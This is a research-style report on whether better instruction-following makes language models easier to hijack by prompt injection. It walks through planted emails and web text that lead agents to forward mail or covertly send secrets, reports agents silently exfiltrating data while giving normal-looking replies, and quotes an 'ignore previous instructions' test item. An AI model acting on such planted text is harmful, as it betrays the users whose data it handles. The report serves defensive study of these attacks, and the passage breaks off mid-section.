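# Whether stronger instruction-following makes AI models more vulnerable to prompt injection

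## What prompt injection is and what the question asks

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker places instructions in text that the model processes, and the attack succeeds if the model follows them against the wishes of the people it works for. Developers train language models to follow instructions, and much of the models' usefulness comes from that training. The question is whether the same training also makes them easier to attack in this way.

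Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to summarise an inbox, and the assistant can search the mail account, open messages and forward them. One unread email, from a stranger, has a line near the bottom asking any assistant that processes the message to forward certain other emails to an outside address. The attack works only if the assistant forwards them, and the user may never notice, because the summary can look normal. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a similar example to explain the risk to its browser assistant, but there the attacker hides the line from the user by writing it in white text. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a less conspicuous attack from a public contest in attacking such systems, in which the planted text asks the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read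 and leave it out of the summary.

An assistant of this kind is an agent, meaning a language model connected to tools, which are programs it can call to search, send or edit things. The prompt is all the text the model processes to produce its next output. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role such as developer, user or tool. To open the inbox, the model writes a message addressed to the mail program. The application runs the program and adds its output, the tool result, to the conversation as a new message. The model then runs again on the whole conversation. The stranger's line is now in the same prompt as the user's request, and the model computes its next words from the entire prompt. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National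 Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) points out that nothing inside the model enforces a boundary between the instructions in a prompt and the data.

In the inbox case, it is clear enough that the user should win over the stranger, because only the user is a principal, a party whose instructions the model is meant to follow. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) recognises three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the businesses that build products on the model, and the users of those products. Tool results, documents and search results are not principals. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Anthropic wants the model to treat those instructions as information about the email and keep taking direction from its principals. OpenAI has much the same rule, giving tool results and quoted text "no authority" by default.

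The words "by default" matter because the role label on a message does not always settle whose instruction it is. A user may tell the agent to carry out the steps on a company wiki page. The page reaches the model as a tool result, but its steps then carry the user's authority. A user may also paste in an article without reading to the end, so that a malicious postscript arrives inside the user's own message. OpenAI discusses both cases and in both wants the model to check before doing anything suspicious. An agent that ignored every instruction in every tool result would be safe from the stranger's email but could not follow the wiki page. The model therefore needs source tracking, which means telling which text comes from a principal and which is only material to work on, and acting accordingly.

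The inbox attack is an indirect prompt injection, because the attacker only writes something the assistant will later retrieve. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) introduced that term. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the usual parties as a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an outside source with no legitimate authority to direct the agent. In a direct injection, which was the original case, the attacker is the user. Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), a day after Riley Goodside showed that a sentence inside a text to be translated could make the model do something else instead. Developers at the time built products by joining their own instructions and the customer's text into one string. Willison compared this to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form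 ends up running as a database command, and hoped for a similar fix, with separate slots for instructions and data. By April 2023 Willison had concluded that this separation was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture of language models.

### How a model comes to follow instructions

Pretraining trains a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a huge body of writing. A model fresh from pretraining continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a request with an answer or with three more requests of the same kind. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried to make GPT-3 do what users want rather than just continue text. They began with instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning, in which they trained GPT-3 to imitate good responses that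 contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked alternative outputs for another 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which output people would prefer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score, to push the first model towards outputs that the reward model rated highly.

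The effect was large enough that human raters preferred the outputs of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) to those of the untuned GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Size and instruction following are therefore separate, and an experiment can vary one while holding the other constant.

Current recipes keep this outline but rely much more on automated judgement. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) divides post-training, the training done after pretraining, into imitation of examples, tuning against a learned judge of preference, and reinforcement learning scored by a program such as a unit test. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents a full recipe from Amazon, which begins with about nine million example conversations and later has a stage for instruction following, where another language model grades the answers against a rubric.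 That stage alone raised the model's score on IFBench, a test of how exactly a model meets the constraints in a prompt, from 63.8 to 77.8. People mean this sort of gain when they call a model better at following instructions, and such tests usually contain only legitimate instructions.

Ouyang and colleagues also found that their model could follow instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, although both were very rare in the fine-tuning data. The model had learned something like a general notion of following instructions. This raises the worry about injection, because such a general tendency might well extend to a line in a stranger's email. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes supervised fine-tuning as teaching a model to recognise instructions and respond to them. A model could learn to do both without learning anything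 about who wrote the instruction.

A model could also learn from its training how to treat tool results. Nearly 40% of the examples in Chang and colleagues' first stage are general agent tasks. In these examples, tool results appear as context, and the model is trained only on its own turns. It therefore sees many tool results used as material for the user's task. Experiments are needed to show whether it learns to use them this way, and whether it still does when an attacker tries to prevent it.

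### Two hypotheses

One view, which this report calls the obedience hypothesis, is that models become more susceptible to prompt injection as they get better at following instructions. The reasoning is that a model that responds more readily and exactly to instructions will also respond that way to instructions planted by an attacker. Li, Peng and colleagues (2023) raised this possibility early in *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection*, writing that strong instruction following "might have also amplified the risks" of attack.

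The source-tracking hypothesis is that models become less susceptible to prompt injection as they improve, because better models are better at working out whose request they are serving. According to Li and colleagues, this requires a model to understand how the prompt is structured and identify the user's query as the request to act on, whatever the retrieved text contains. On this view, following instructions well includes knowing which ones to follow.

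The two make different predictions when something about the model changes. In the table, "thinking" means the reasoning text that some models write before they answer or act. Users of some models can switch it off or set it to different levels of effort.

| What changes | Obedience hypothesis | Source-tracking hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Size, with the same training | Larger models act on planted instructions more often | Larger models act on them less often |
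| Training | More instruction tuning makes attacks easier, and training against attacks costs some obedience to legitimate instructions | Training on whose instructions count makes attacks harder at little cost to legitimate ones |
| Reasoning effort | More thinking helps the model carry out whatever instructions it finds, planted ones included | More thinking gives the model more chances to notice where an instruction came from |
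| Model generation | Newer models are easier to hijack unless developers add specific defences | Newer models are harder to hijack as their general ability grows |

Both mechanisms could operate in the same model. If instruction following and source tracking improve together, susceptibility depends on which improves faster, and it might rise over one range of ability and fall over another. A hijack also takes several steps, from registering the planted line to completing the action, so an attack on a very weak model can fail because the model cannot use the forwarding tool, even if it never recognized the planted line as suspect.

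The prediction about generations is the hardest to test, because developers also train newer models to resist injection. Anthropic trains Claude on simulated web pages that contain injections and rewards it for refusing to comply. OpenAI trains its models on an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of sources with tool results at the bottom. If a company's latest model resists attacks better than the one before, the improvement may come from general ability, this special training or both, so it doesn't rule out the obedience hypothesis. Experiments that change one thing at a time distinguish the two views better. The training row offers a particularly good test, since the obedience hypothesis implies a trade-off between following instructions and resisting injection, and the rival view implies that a model can improve at both.

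### Counting successful attacks

Most of the evidence consists of attack success rates (ASRs), where an ASR is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's aim. An ASR is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as an attack. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by attempts, counting one attempt each time a contest participant tried a planted text on a model. Participants submitted only about 68,000 of their 272,000 attempts for judging, so dividing the same successes by submissions would have made the overall rate four times as high. Dziemian and colleagues also report the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded, which is closer to what a determined attacker cares about.

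The number of tries matters as much as the denominator. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. A single attempt fails with probability 1 - p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 - p)^k. The chance of at least one success within k tries is therefore

1 - (1 - p)^k.

With p = 1%, that gives about 14% at k = 15 and about 63% at k = 100. One could truthfully report any of these numbers for the same model. The size of an improvement also depends on the unit. Cutting p from 1% to 0.5% halves the rate per attempt but lowers the rate within 100 attempts only from 63% to 39%.

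Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the share of scenarios broken. It overestimates when scenarios differ in difficulty. If every attack works in one scenario out of a hundred and none works in the other ninety-nine, the average rate per attempt is 1%, but fifteen tries at each scenario will break only 1% of them, not the 14% the formula predicts. It can underestimate when attackers learn, because they reuse what works. Dziemian and colleagues saw successes against some models speed up partway through the contest, and they suggest that participants had found effective strategies and were reapplying them. They also identified five families of nearly identical attacks that worked across several models and scenarios; in four of the five, a single participant had written every attack in the family. A small number of skilled people had a disproportionate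 influence on the totals, and participants chose where to spend their effort. The formula therefore shows how far apart two correct figures for one model can be, but it can't reliably convert a published rate per attempt into a rate per scenario.

ASR also depends on who does the attacking. Some tests use a static attack set, a fixed collection of attacks that researchers replay against every model. This makes models easy to compare, but developers may have trained a newer model on similar attacks, in which case a low ASR partly reflects familiarity. A fixed set also favours some models over others if researchers collected the attacks by breaking particular systems. An adaptive attacker, whether a person or a program, looks at how the model responds and revises the attack. Anthropic's internal attacker, for instance, tries and combines many known techniques and gets 100 attempts in each test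 environment. Dziemian and colleagues warn that recent adaptive attacks have easily got past defences whose developers had reported an ASR of zero. Adaptive tests are more realistic but harder to compare, because the result depends on the attacker's skill and persistence as well as on the model.

Capability is how well a model does tasks when nobody is attacking it, and robustness is how well it keeps to its principals' instructions when somebody is. Studies need to measure the two separately, because a model that solves graduate-level physics problems may still follow a planted instruction to forward the emails. Dziemian and colleagues take capability from GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Li and colleagues take instruction following from a public leaderboard, AlpacaEval, and measure resistance to planted questions in their own experiment. An agent that never opens the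 inbox has an ASR of zero but can't do the user's email tasks either, so careful agent tests also report utility, the share of the user's own tasks that the agent completes.

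## The arguments on each side

*Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) gives the simplest version of the obedience hypothesis. Models often follow instructions in the text a user wants them to work on. The survey conjectures that this happens because fine-tuning has made models very good at recognising and following instructions, even when the instructions are only part of the data. Larger models follow instructions better, so they should be easier for an attacker to manipulate.

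In 2023, the evidence that stronger instruction-following makes models more vulnerable to prompt injection was thin. Perez and Ribeiro had attacked an OpenAI model the year before and made it abandon its assigned task 58.6% of the time, while the company's less powerful models resisted better. Zhang and Ippolito had tried to make models reveal a developer's private instructions, using fewer than 20 queries per attack. They succeeded 73.1% of the time with Vicuna-13B, a small open model, 89% with GPT-3.5 and 81.9% with GPT-4. Shayegani and colleagues attributed Vicuna's lower figure to weaker instruction-following, but GPT-4 was the strongest of the three and leaked less than GPT-3.5. Zhang and Ippolito's attacker was also the user, so their experiment did not test whether a model can tell its user from a stranger. *Data Security in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, still repeats the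 claim almost unchanged.

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, develop the argument further. They built an agent that fetches a preview of any web address its user mentions, and planted text in web pages telling the agent to send a secret from its context to an outside server. The user asked only for a summary. In 88% of 480 runs the agent contacted the attacker's server, and in 95% of the successful attacks its reply to the user looked normal. The model was Qwen2.5 7B, which is small, and the researchers ask whether larger commercial models would do better. They suspect that such models would do worse, because of what they call a capability–vulnerability trade-off. It has four premises:

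- A model that uses tools more reliably is more likely to produce a tool call when something prompts it to.
- Stronger instruction following can increase compliance with injected instructions.
- A larger context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, leaves more room for injected text.
- Better reasoning makes attacks with several steps easier to execute.

They add that a model which followed instructions perfectly would carry out injected ones exactly as written. They don't expect safety training to prevent this, because much of it teaches models to refuse openly harmful requests, and an injection can present the harmful action as a routine part of a legitimate task.

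All of this is a prediction. Lan and colleagues tested only one model, citing terms of service and legal risk, and they concede that larger or differently trained models may resist some of their attacks. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) offers some support. It tested JATMO, a defence that trains a model for a single task instead of general instruction-following. JATMO cut attack success by up to 90% relative to GPT-3.5, and the models that wrote better text were also easier to attack. However, even models without instruction tuning tended to act on imperative phrasing, which the paper attributes to the tutorials and how-to pages in pretraining data.

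### Two meanings of instruction following

Whether a model that follows instructions perfectly would be vulnerable to prompt injection depends on whose instructions it follows. Under OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, a model that follows an instruction in a stranger's email has disobeyed. The reply to the trade-off argument is therefore that a successful injection is a failure to follow instructions.

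One of the *Silent Egress* experiments illustrates the reply. Lan and colleagues added a rule to the system prompt telling the agent never to follow instructions from web content. The agent still sent the secret out in two thirds of 30 runs, down from all of them without the rule. A perfect instruction follower would have obeyed the rule and sent nothing. In a separate test, they wrapped the web content in tags and told the model to treat everything inside as untrusted data, which made no difference. The model failed in these runs because it didn't follow its developer's instructions closely enough.

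The runs without the rule fit the reply less well. In those runs, the system prompt described only the format for calling tools, and the user's request for a summary did not forbid anything. A very literal agent could write the summary and send the secret without contradicting either the system prompt or the user. Calling this disobedience assumes a standing rule against following instructions in web pages, and the model has to get that rule from somewhere. *The Instruction Hierarchy: Training LLMs to Prioritize Privileged Instructions* (2024) treats the absence of such a rule as an underlying cause of these attacks. It compares a language model to an operating system that runs every instruction in kernel mode, with full access to the machine. It proposes training models to give instructions different levels of privilege, much as ordinary operating systems do with programs.

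"Instruction following" thus covers two abilities. The first is acting on imperative text, which means working out what a command requires and meeting all its conditions. The second is source tracking, which means doing this only for commands from the model's principals. The phrase refers only to the first ability in the trade-off argument but to both in the reply. Yi, Kiciman and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, divide source tracking further. They conjecture that attacks succeed because models have difficulty telling background text from instructions and don't know that they shouldn't act on instructions in outside content. A model could recognise that a line came from a web page and still act on it.

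Stronger instruction-following can also help the defender. *Raccoon* (2024), a benchmark of attempts to extract developers' private instructions, found that more capable models were more vulnerable when they had no protection. When the researchers added an instruction to keep the private instructions secret, GPT-4 followed instructions well enough that its worst-case susceptibility to single attacks fell from around 99% to 3%. The same kind of instruction did little for Gemini Pro and most versions of GPT-3.5, and almost nothing for two open models.

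### What ordinary tests leave out

Standard instruction-following tests can't distinguish a model that acts on every command in its prompt from one that is equally good at carrying out commands but acts only on those from its principals, the people it is meant to obey. Every command in such a test, such as "write three paragraphs and don't use the letter q", comes from a principal, so the two models behave identically and get the same score, however many questions the test has. A test can distinguish them only if it includes some commands that the model should not follow.

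Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, built a test with this missing half. They treat a model g as a function of two inputs, an instruction s and some data d, and they add a small extra request x, the probe, to one or the other. The separation score is

sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ],

where D measures how much two distributions of outputs differ and E is the average over many examples. If a model treats the probe the same way wherever it appears, the two outputs match and the score is zero. If it answers the probe among the instructions and only processes it among the data, the score is high.

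The exact quantity is impossible to compute for real models, so the researchers estimate it using probes, which are questions whose answers contain a telltale word. In one example, the task is to judge the sentiment of a paragraph about a product launch, and the probe is a question about the name for a group of crows. The word "murder" is very unlikely to appear in the output unless the model has answered the probe. The utility score is the share of probes that produce the telltale word when placed among the instructions, so it is in effect an ordinary instruction-following test. The estimated separation score is the share of those successful probes that do not produce the word when placed in the data.

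GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had similar utility scores, at 79.2% and 83.3%, but GPT-4 scored much lower on separation, at 20.8% against 56.6%. Taken alone, this result favours the obedience hypothesis, because the stronger model acted on the probe more often. Zverev and colleagues then wrote prompts that told the models which part was the task and which was only data. GPT-4's separation rose to 95.3%, the highest of any model given such prompts, and its utility rose to 96.6%. Its low first score may partly reflect a reasonable reading of an unclear prompt, because the data arrived in the user's message and models learn to answer users. The improvement also calls for some caution, because GPT-4 had generated much of the test material.

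Changing how a model represents its input can also affect how well it separates instructions from data. In *ASIDE* (2025), researchers rotated the internal vectors that stand for data, so that the model represented data and instructions differently from its first layer onward. After standard instruction tuning, with no special safety training, it separated the two better than ordinary models did. Instruction tuning alone therefore doesn't determine how well a model separates them.

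### Three steps to a hijack

An attack has to get through three steps. The model has to register the injected instruction, meaning that it reads the text and takes in what it asks for. It has to adopt the instruction as something to act on. Then it has to carry the instruction out. The chance of a hijack is the product

P(hijack) = P(registers) × P(adopts, if it has registered) × P(carries out, if it has adopted).

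Each probability after the first is conditional on the step before, so the steps need not be independent. The example below applies the formula to three invented models.

| Invented model | Registers | Adopts | Carries out | Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 14% |
| Competent, poor source tracking | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 71% |
| Competent, good source tracking | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 2% |

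The weak model and the competent one with poor source tracking are equally willing to adopt a stranger's instruction, but the competent model's hijack rate is five times as high. Almost all of that rise comes from competence. Had the weak model improved only at registering instructions, its rate would have gone from 14% to 16%, whereas improving only at carrying them out would have raised it to 65%. The rate then falls to 2% because better source tracking cuts adoption by a factor of 40. Competence also increases at that point, which on its own would have pushed the rate to about 74%.

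If general ability improves competence early and source tracking later, growing ability would first raise the hijack rate and then lower it, without any change in the underlying cause. Researchers have seen a rise followed by a fall in tests of one model family at different sizes.

Real attacks fail at each of these steps. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tested instructions written in invisible characters, which a model must decode before it can obey. With no tools and no hint about the encoding, models complied at most 1.1% of the time, and compliance became common only when they had both tools and directions for decoding. The low figure reflects a failure to read the instructions, so a model that reads them better could lose that protection. The same experiment shows that adoption can change separately from reading. Adding wording that told the model to disregard its earlier instructions lowered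 compliance from 32.0% to 23.9% for Anthropic's Opus model and from 11.8% to 6.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but raised it from 43.7% to 59.6% for Anthropic's Sonnet. *Reverse CAPTCHA* suggests that Opus and GPT-5.2 had learned to resist openly hostile phrasing, while the commanding tone may have made Sonnet more obedient.

A model can look secure because it fails to carry out an injected instruction correctly. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes planted text that told Google's Gemini model to email private data to an attacker, with a placeholder marking where the data should go. Gemini often sent the email without replacing the placeholder, so it tried to follow the instruction but didn't leak the data. When Lan and colleagues asked their agent to split the secret into four pieces and send each separately, the success rate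 fell by 17 to 37 percentage points, depending on where in the page the instruction sat. Some of that drop may have occurred before the agent tried to carry out the instruction, since they suspect that the model also pays less attention to long instructions. Google's report on *Gemini 2.5* (2025) similarly attributes an older small model's lower ASR against some attacks to lower capability rather than greater resilience. That model was Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.

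### What would count against each argument

Only one of the trade-off argument's four premises is about adoption. The other three are plausible empirical claims about the other steps. More reliable tool use and better reasoning help a model carry out an attack, and a larger context window gives it more injected text to register. But all three could be true of a model whose hijack rate was falling, as in the last row of the table. The argument therefore works only if stronger instruction following makes models adopt injected instructions more often, or at least if adoption doesn't fall much.

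An experiment could refute that premise by giving a model more ordinary instruction tuning and then planting an instruction so easy that the model could have carried it out before the extra training. If the model followed the planted instruction no more often than before, the premise would be wrong for that model and that training. No experiment can test the claim about the perfect instruction follower, because it depends on how "instruction following" is defined. The claim is true if the term means acting on all imperative text and false if it includes respecting the rank of whoever is speaking.

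The reply's central claim has the same weakness. Obeying an injection counts as a failure because developers don't want models to do it, so no measurement could disprove the claim, and calling it a failure doesn't make it rarer. To predict that better models will be safer, the source-tracking hypothesis must also claim that source tracking improves with general ability. Evidence against it would be a series of increasingly capable models that followed planted instructions just as often, even when the prompt clearly identified which text was data.

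Shi and colleagues report something close to this from attacks on successive versions of Gemini from early 2024. General ability improved dramatically without similar gains in robustness, and occasionally a model that followed instructions better was easier to attack. These results count against expecting safety to improve by itself, and the researchers conclude that in the short term it will take deliberate reasoning about attacks, in training or in use. The results are weaker evidence about adoption, because ASR combines all three steps. A new version that adopted fewer injections but completed more of those it adopted could show no change in ASR. The researchers suspect a similar effect in Gemini 2.5, whose greater capability they think offset part of what it gained from training against attacks.

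Some training experiments find a trade-off between resisting injections and obeying principals, as the obedience hypothesis predicts. But if tracking the source of an instruction is a separate skill, the size of that trade-off should depend on how well the training teaches models to tell principals' instructions from injected ones.

### Why correlations do not settle it

Much of the early case that stronger instruction-following makes models more vulnerable rests on correlations across models. Yi and colleagues compared 25 models and found a correlation of 0.64 between attack success rate and a public rating of chat ability. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) reports a correlation of 0.63 between attack success and model size across ten models. The researchers wrote that they "suspect" better instruction following is the reason, which the correlation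 can suggest but not establish.

Better instruction following is one explanation, but a correlation with attack success rate (ASR) does not show which step produced it. Zverev and colleagues favour a competence explanation for their own results, because small models may struggle to do the user's task and the probe at once, while larger ones manage both. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) also describes a capability–vulnerability trade-off, after finding Qwen3-4B easier to attack than Gemma3-4B. But Gemma3-4B also completed fewer of its ordinary tasks, and the paper acknowledges that its resistance may come partly from an inability to follow complex instructions about tools. The paper also reports that attacks optimised on open models succeeded less than 1% of the time against the far more capable GPT-5. This doesn't clearly support source tracking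 either, because such attacks often depend on quirks of the model they were built on.

Whether instruction-following ability correlates positively or negatively with hijacking can also depend on which models are tested. In the table above, hijacking rises with ability from the weak model to the competent one with poor source tracking, but falls as ability rises between the two competent models. Samples of models from 2023 and 2026 could therefore show opposite correlations, and both results could be correct.

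Comparisons across models from different developers are hard to interpret because the models differ in much more than ability. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as command-line agents and counted an attack as successful only if it influenced what the agent did or decided. Models that took more steps on unattacked tasks had higher attack success rates (ASRs), with a correlation of about 0.50. Within a single model, however, the correlation between the length of a run and the success of the attack was about zero. Some other trait of the models that take many steps may therefore explain their vulnerability. Capability, measured by a test of general knowledge and reasoning, had a weak negative correlation with ASR (-0.28), which may also reflect other differences between the models. Dziemian and colleagues concluded from their contest that a model's family and training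 recipe matter more than its raw capability.

In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 each completed 92.5% of tasks when they were not under attack. Under attack, a language model acting as judge found GPT-5 compromised in 26.3% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 12.6%. GPT-5 often treated injected instructions as prerequisites for the user's task and carried them out alongside it. Since the two models were equally competent without attacks, the difference probably lies in how readily they adopted injected instructions. The size of the difference is uncertain, because automatic checks for traces of the attack, such as altered credentials, showed a smaller gap, with rates of 25.8% and 19.6%. The comparison also can't show what caused the difference, since OpenAI may have changed many things between the two models.

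## Tests of one model family at different sizes

The claim that larger models are easier to hijack comes from experiments in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that ran from June to October 2022. The organisers offered cash for tasks that show inverse scaling, meaning that language models do worse on them as the models get larger. They received 99 submissions and awarded 11 prizes, including one for a task called Prompt Injection. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reported the full results in June 2023. A study of machine translation followed in March 2024.

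Both studies compare small and large models from the same family. Models in a family usually share their training data and recipe, which removes many of the differences that make comparisons between developers hard to interpret. But the models all date from 2023 or earlier, before OpenAI published its work on training an instruction hierarchy, so the results describe the effect of size on models without that kind of training.

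### The Prompt Injection task

Four contestants, Derik Kauffman, Aaron Kirtland, Andrew Gritsevskiy and Joe Cavanagh, wrote the task, which has 1,000 items. Each prompt begins with an instruction to repeat or capitalise the sentences the model receives and not to follow any instructions in them. After a few worked examples, the last sentence contains a command, and the model should treat it like the others instead of obeying it.

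In one item, the model has to capitalise sentences, and a worked example turns "four days later, there was Pooh" into "Four days later, there was Pooh". The final sentence starts with "Ignore" and tells the model to disregard its previous instructions and list the Seven Dwarves. The correct next word is "Ignore", but a model that obeyed the injected instruction would start naming dwarves instead.

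The contest covered nine series of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta, with 1.6 million to 280 billion parameters. Their training compute ranged from about 10^18 to more than 10^23 arithmetic operations. Six of the series had only been pretrained. OpenAI had fine-tuned a seventh, GPT-3 FeedME, on model outputs that people rated highly. Anthropic had tuned the other two to behave like a helpful chatbot, one of them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

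McKenzie and colleagues measured performance by loss, which is high when a model gives the correct continuation a low probability. Loss was high for the smallest models and had dropped by the time training compute reached about 10^21 operations. Beyond that point, it rose in every series. Performance thus improved with size and then worsened, which they call inverted-U scaling. Series that started with larger models showed only the worsening.

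The organisers also tested Anthropic's pretrained models at 15 points during training. The larger models got better at the task and then worse as training went on, while the smaller ones only got better. So more training text can also cause the decline, even when a model's size stays fixed.

### Why a loss is not an attack success rate

The loss on one item is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct continuation, and the reported figure is the average over items. This average can rank two models in the opposite order from their attack success rates. Suppose model A gives the correct continuation a probability of 60% on every item, for a loss of 0.51. Model B gives it 99% on nine items out of ten and 0.1% on the tenth, for a higher average loss of 0.70. If both models sample from these probabilities, A gets the continuation wrong 40% of the time and B only 11%.

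Loss can also rise while behaviour stays the same. A model that gives the correct word a probability of 1% is already failing almost every time, but if the probability drops to 0.1%, its loss rises from 4.6 to 6.9. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that growing confidence in wrong answers could produce the trend. A wrong word also doesn't necessarily mean that the model followed the injected instruction, since a model that answered with a blank line or a question would get a high loss too.

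The measure can also miss a successful injection. A reader of the contest results tested text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model newer than those in the contest, on an item whose planted command asked for the first US president. The model copied the sentence correctly and then added "George Washington". A loss that scores only the first word would count this as a success, although the model also followed the planted command.

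### Explanations for the decline

McKenzie and colleagues explain the inverted U by proposing that obeying a command takes more ability than continuing a pattern. The smallest models can't do even the original task. By about 10^21 operations, models can follow the pattern in the worked examples, which is enough to copy a sentence, but they can't yet obey a command. Still larger models begin to follow the commands inside the sentences, and their loss rises.

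The same account may explain why the models with the highest loss at large scale were in the FeedME and RLHF series. Both series had extra training in doing what people ask, which would make them more likely to obey injected instructions. This is a problem for the source-tracking hypothesis, because every prompt also included an explicit rule against obeying them, and models that are better at following instructions should have been better at following that rule too.

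However, the high losses may have other causes. Anthropic's tuned models are meant to receive input as a dialogue, but the organisers gave them plain text and say this may have influenced the results. A chatbot may also comment on an odd prompt instead of copying the last sentence, which raises the loss whether or not the model obeys the command.

The task's creators explained the result somewhat differently. They suggested that larger models have been trained on many more examples of people following commands, and so follow commands whatever the context. McKenzie and colleagues accordingly put the task in a group they call "strong prior", along with tasks in which large models correct a spelling mistake they were told to copy or finish a famous quotation in the usual way despite a request to change it. This explanation concerns whether a model adopts an injected instruction, whereas the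 inverted-U account concerns whether it can carry the instruction out. One loss per model can't separate the two.

McKenzie and colleagues expected susceptibility to prompt injection to keep growing with scale, because developers trained models without distinguishing instructions, user inputs and model outputs. But they added that training with special markers, or with different internal representations for different parts of the prompt, could reduce the problem. Their forecast therefore depended on developers continuing to train models this way.

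### Was the prompt clear enough?

Readers challenged the task in the comments on the contest announcement. One of them tried the Seven Dwarves item on text-davinci-003 and found that tiny changes to the prompt corrected the model's behaviour. The worked examples in that item all start with a lower-case letter, but the final sentence starts with a capital. When the reader made that letter lower case, the model predicted the first word correctly with a probability above 99%. Replacing "following sentences" with "following inputs" in the opening instruction also worked. The reader suggested that the model defaulted to following instructions because the final sentence looked unlike the examples, which made it unclear how to continue.

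One of the task's authors agreed that a lower-case letter would have been better but doubted that it would affect the overall trend. Some items in the dataset asked the model only to repeat sentences, where capital letters make no difference. The wording also varied at random, with some prompts using "input" and others "sentence".

The reader's test shows that the failure depended partly on how clearly the prompt marked the last sentence as something to capitalise, but it involved only one item and one model, so it can't show that the trend would disappear with better prompts. The original prompt is ambiguous. Its final sentence already has a capital, so the right answer changes nothing, while every worked example shows a change. The prompt is also a single block of text, with no roles to separate the person who set the task from whoever wrote the last line, so a model could read that line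 as the same person changing their mind. The rising loss may therefore partly reflect how larger models resolve this ambiguity. Zverev and colleagues later saw a similar effect in GPT-4, which separated instructions from data far better once the prompt stated which was which.

### Larger models and one more example

In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023) ran all 11 prize tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest PaLM has 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. On six tasks, performance fell with size and then recovered in the largest model, a pattern they call U-shaped scaling. One task improved throughout. They classed the other four, including Prompt Injection, as still showing inverse scaling.

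The paper's best-known chart shows average performance recovering at the largest model size. It covers only the ten tasks with accuracy scores that can be averaged, which excludes Prompt Injection because that task has only a loss. The chart is therefore not evidence that greater scale fixes prompt injection. The figures below convert each loss on that task into the corresponding probability. Because the losses are averages, each figure is a typical probability (a geometric mean), not the share of items the model gets right.

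| PaLM model | Loss, original prompt | Typical probability of the correct continuation | Loss, one demonstration added | Typical probability of the correct continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.3 | 74% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 8 billion | 1.8 | 17% | 0.8 | 45% |
| 62 billion | 2.2 | 11% | 1.2 | 30% |
| 540 billion | 1.7 | 18% | 0.4 | 67% |

The label "inverse" is debatable, since the loss improved a little between 62 and 540 billion parameters. Accuracy on the task about famous quotations followed a fairly similar pattern, going from 54.6% to 33.5%, 31.0% and then 40.2%, and Wei and colleagues called that result U-shaped. Under either label, the 540-billion-parameter model did far worse on Prompt Injection than the 1-billion-parameter model.

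The columns on the right show results for prompts that began with one demonstration, another complete item with its correct answer, so the model could see a planted command being copied instead of obeyed. Models of every size improved, the largest most, and the curve became U-shaped. This fits the view that the original prompt was unclear, because the largest model did much better once it had seen what to do with a command. McKenzie and colleagues also found that more worked examples improved the trend on this task. But an attacker's email does not come with such an example, so the improvement is weak evidence of how the models would cope in ordinary use.

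Wei and colleagues suggest that each prize task contains an easier "distractor" task, which in Prompt Injection is obeying the most recent command. In their account, small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the distractor, and large models ignore it and do the real task. This would reconcile the two hypotheses, because models would first become more likely to obey the command as they get larger, then less likely. Wei and colleagues call the idea speculative, and it only partly fits PaLM's results on Prompt Injection, because the smallest PaLM model had no difficulty with the real task.

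### Translation under attack

Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, moved the experiment to translation, a more useful task. They used a specialised translation model to translate TruthfulQA, a set of 817 factual questions in English, into German, French, Romanian and Russian, and discarded the bad translations. The models under test had to translate these questions into or out of English. In the attacked version, each question began with an instruction to answer it instead of translating it.

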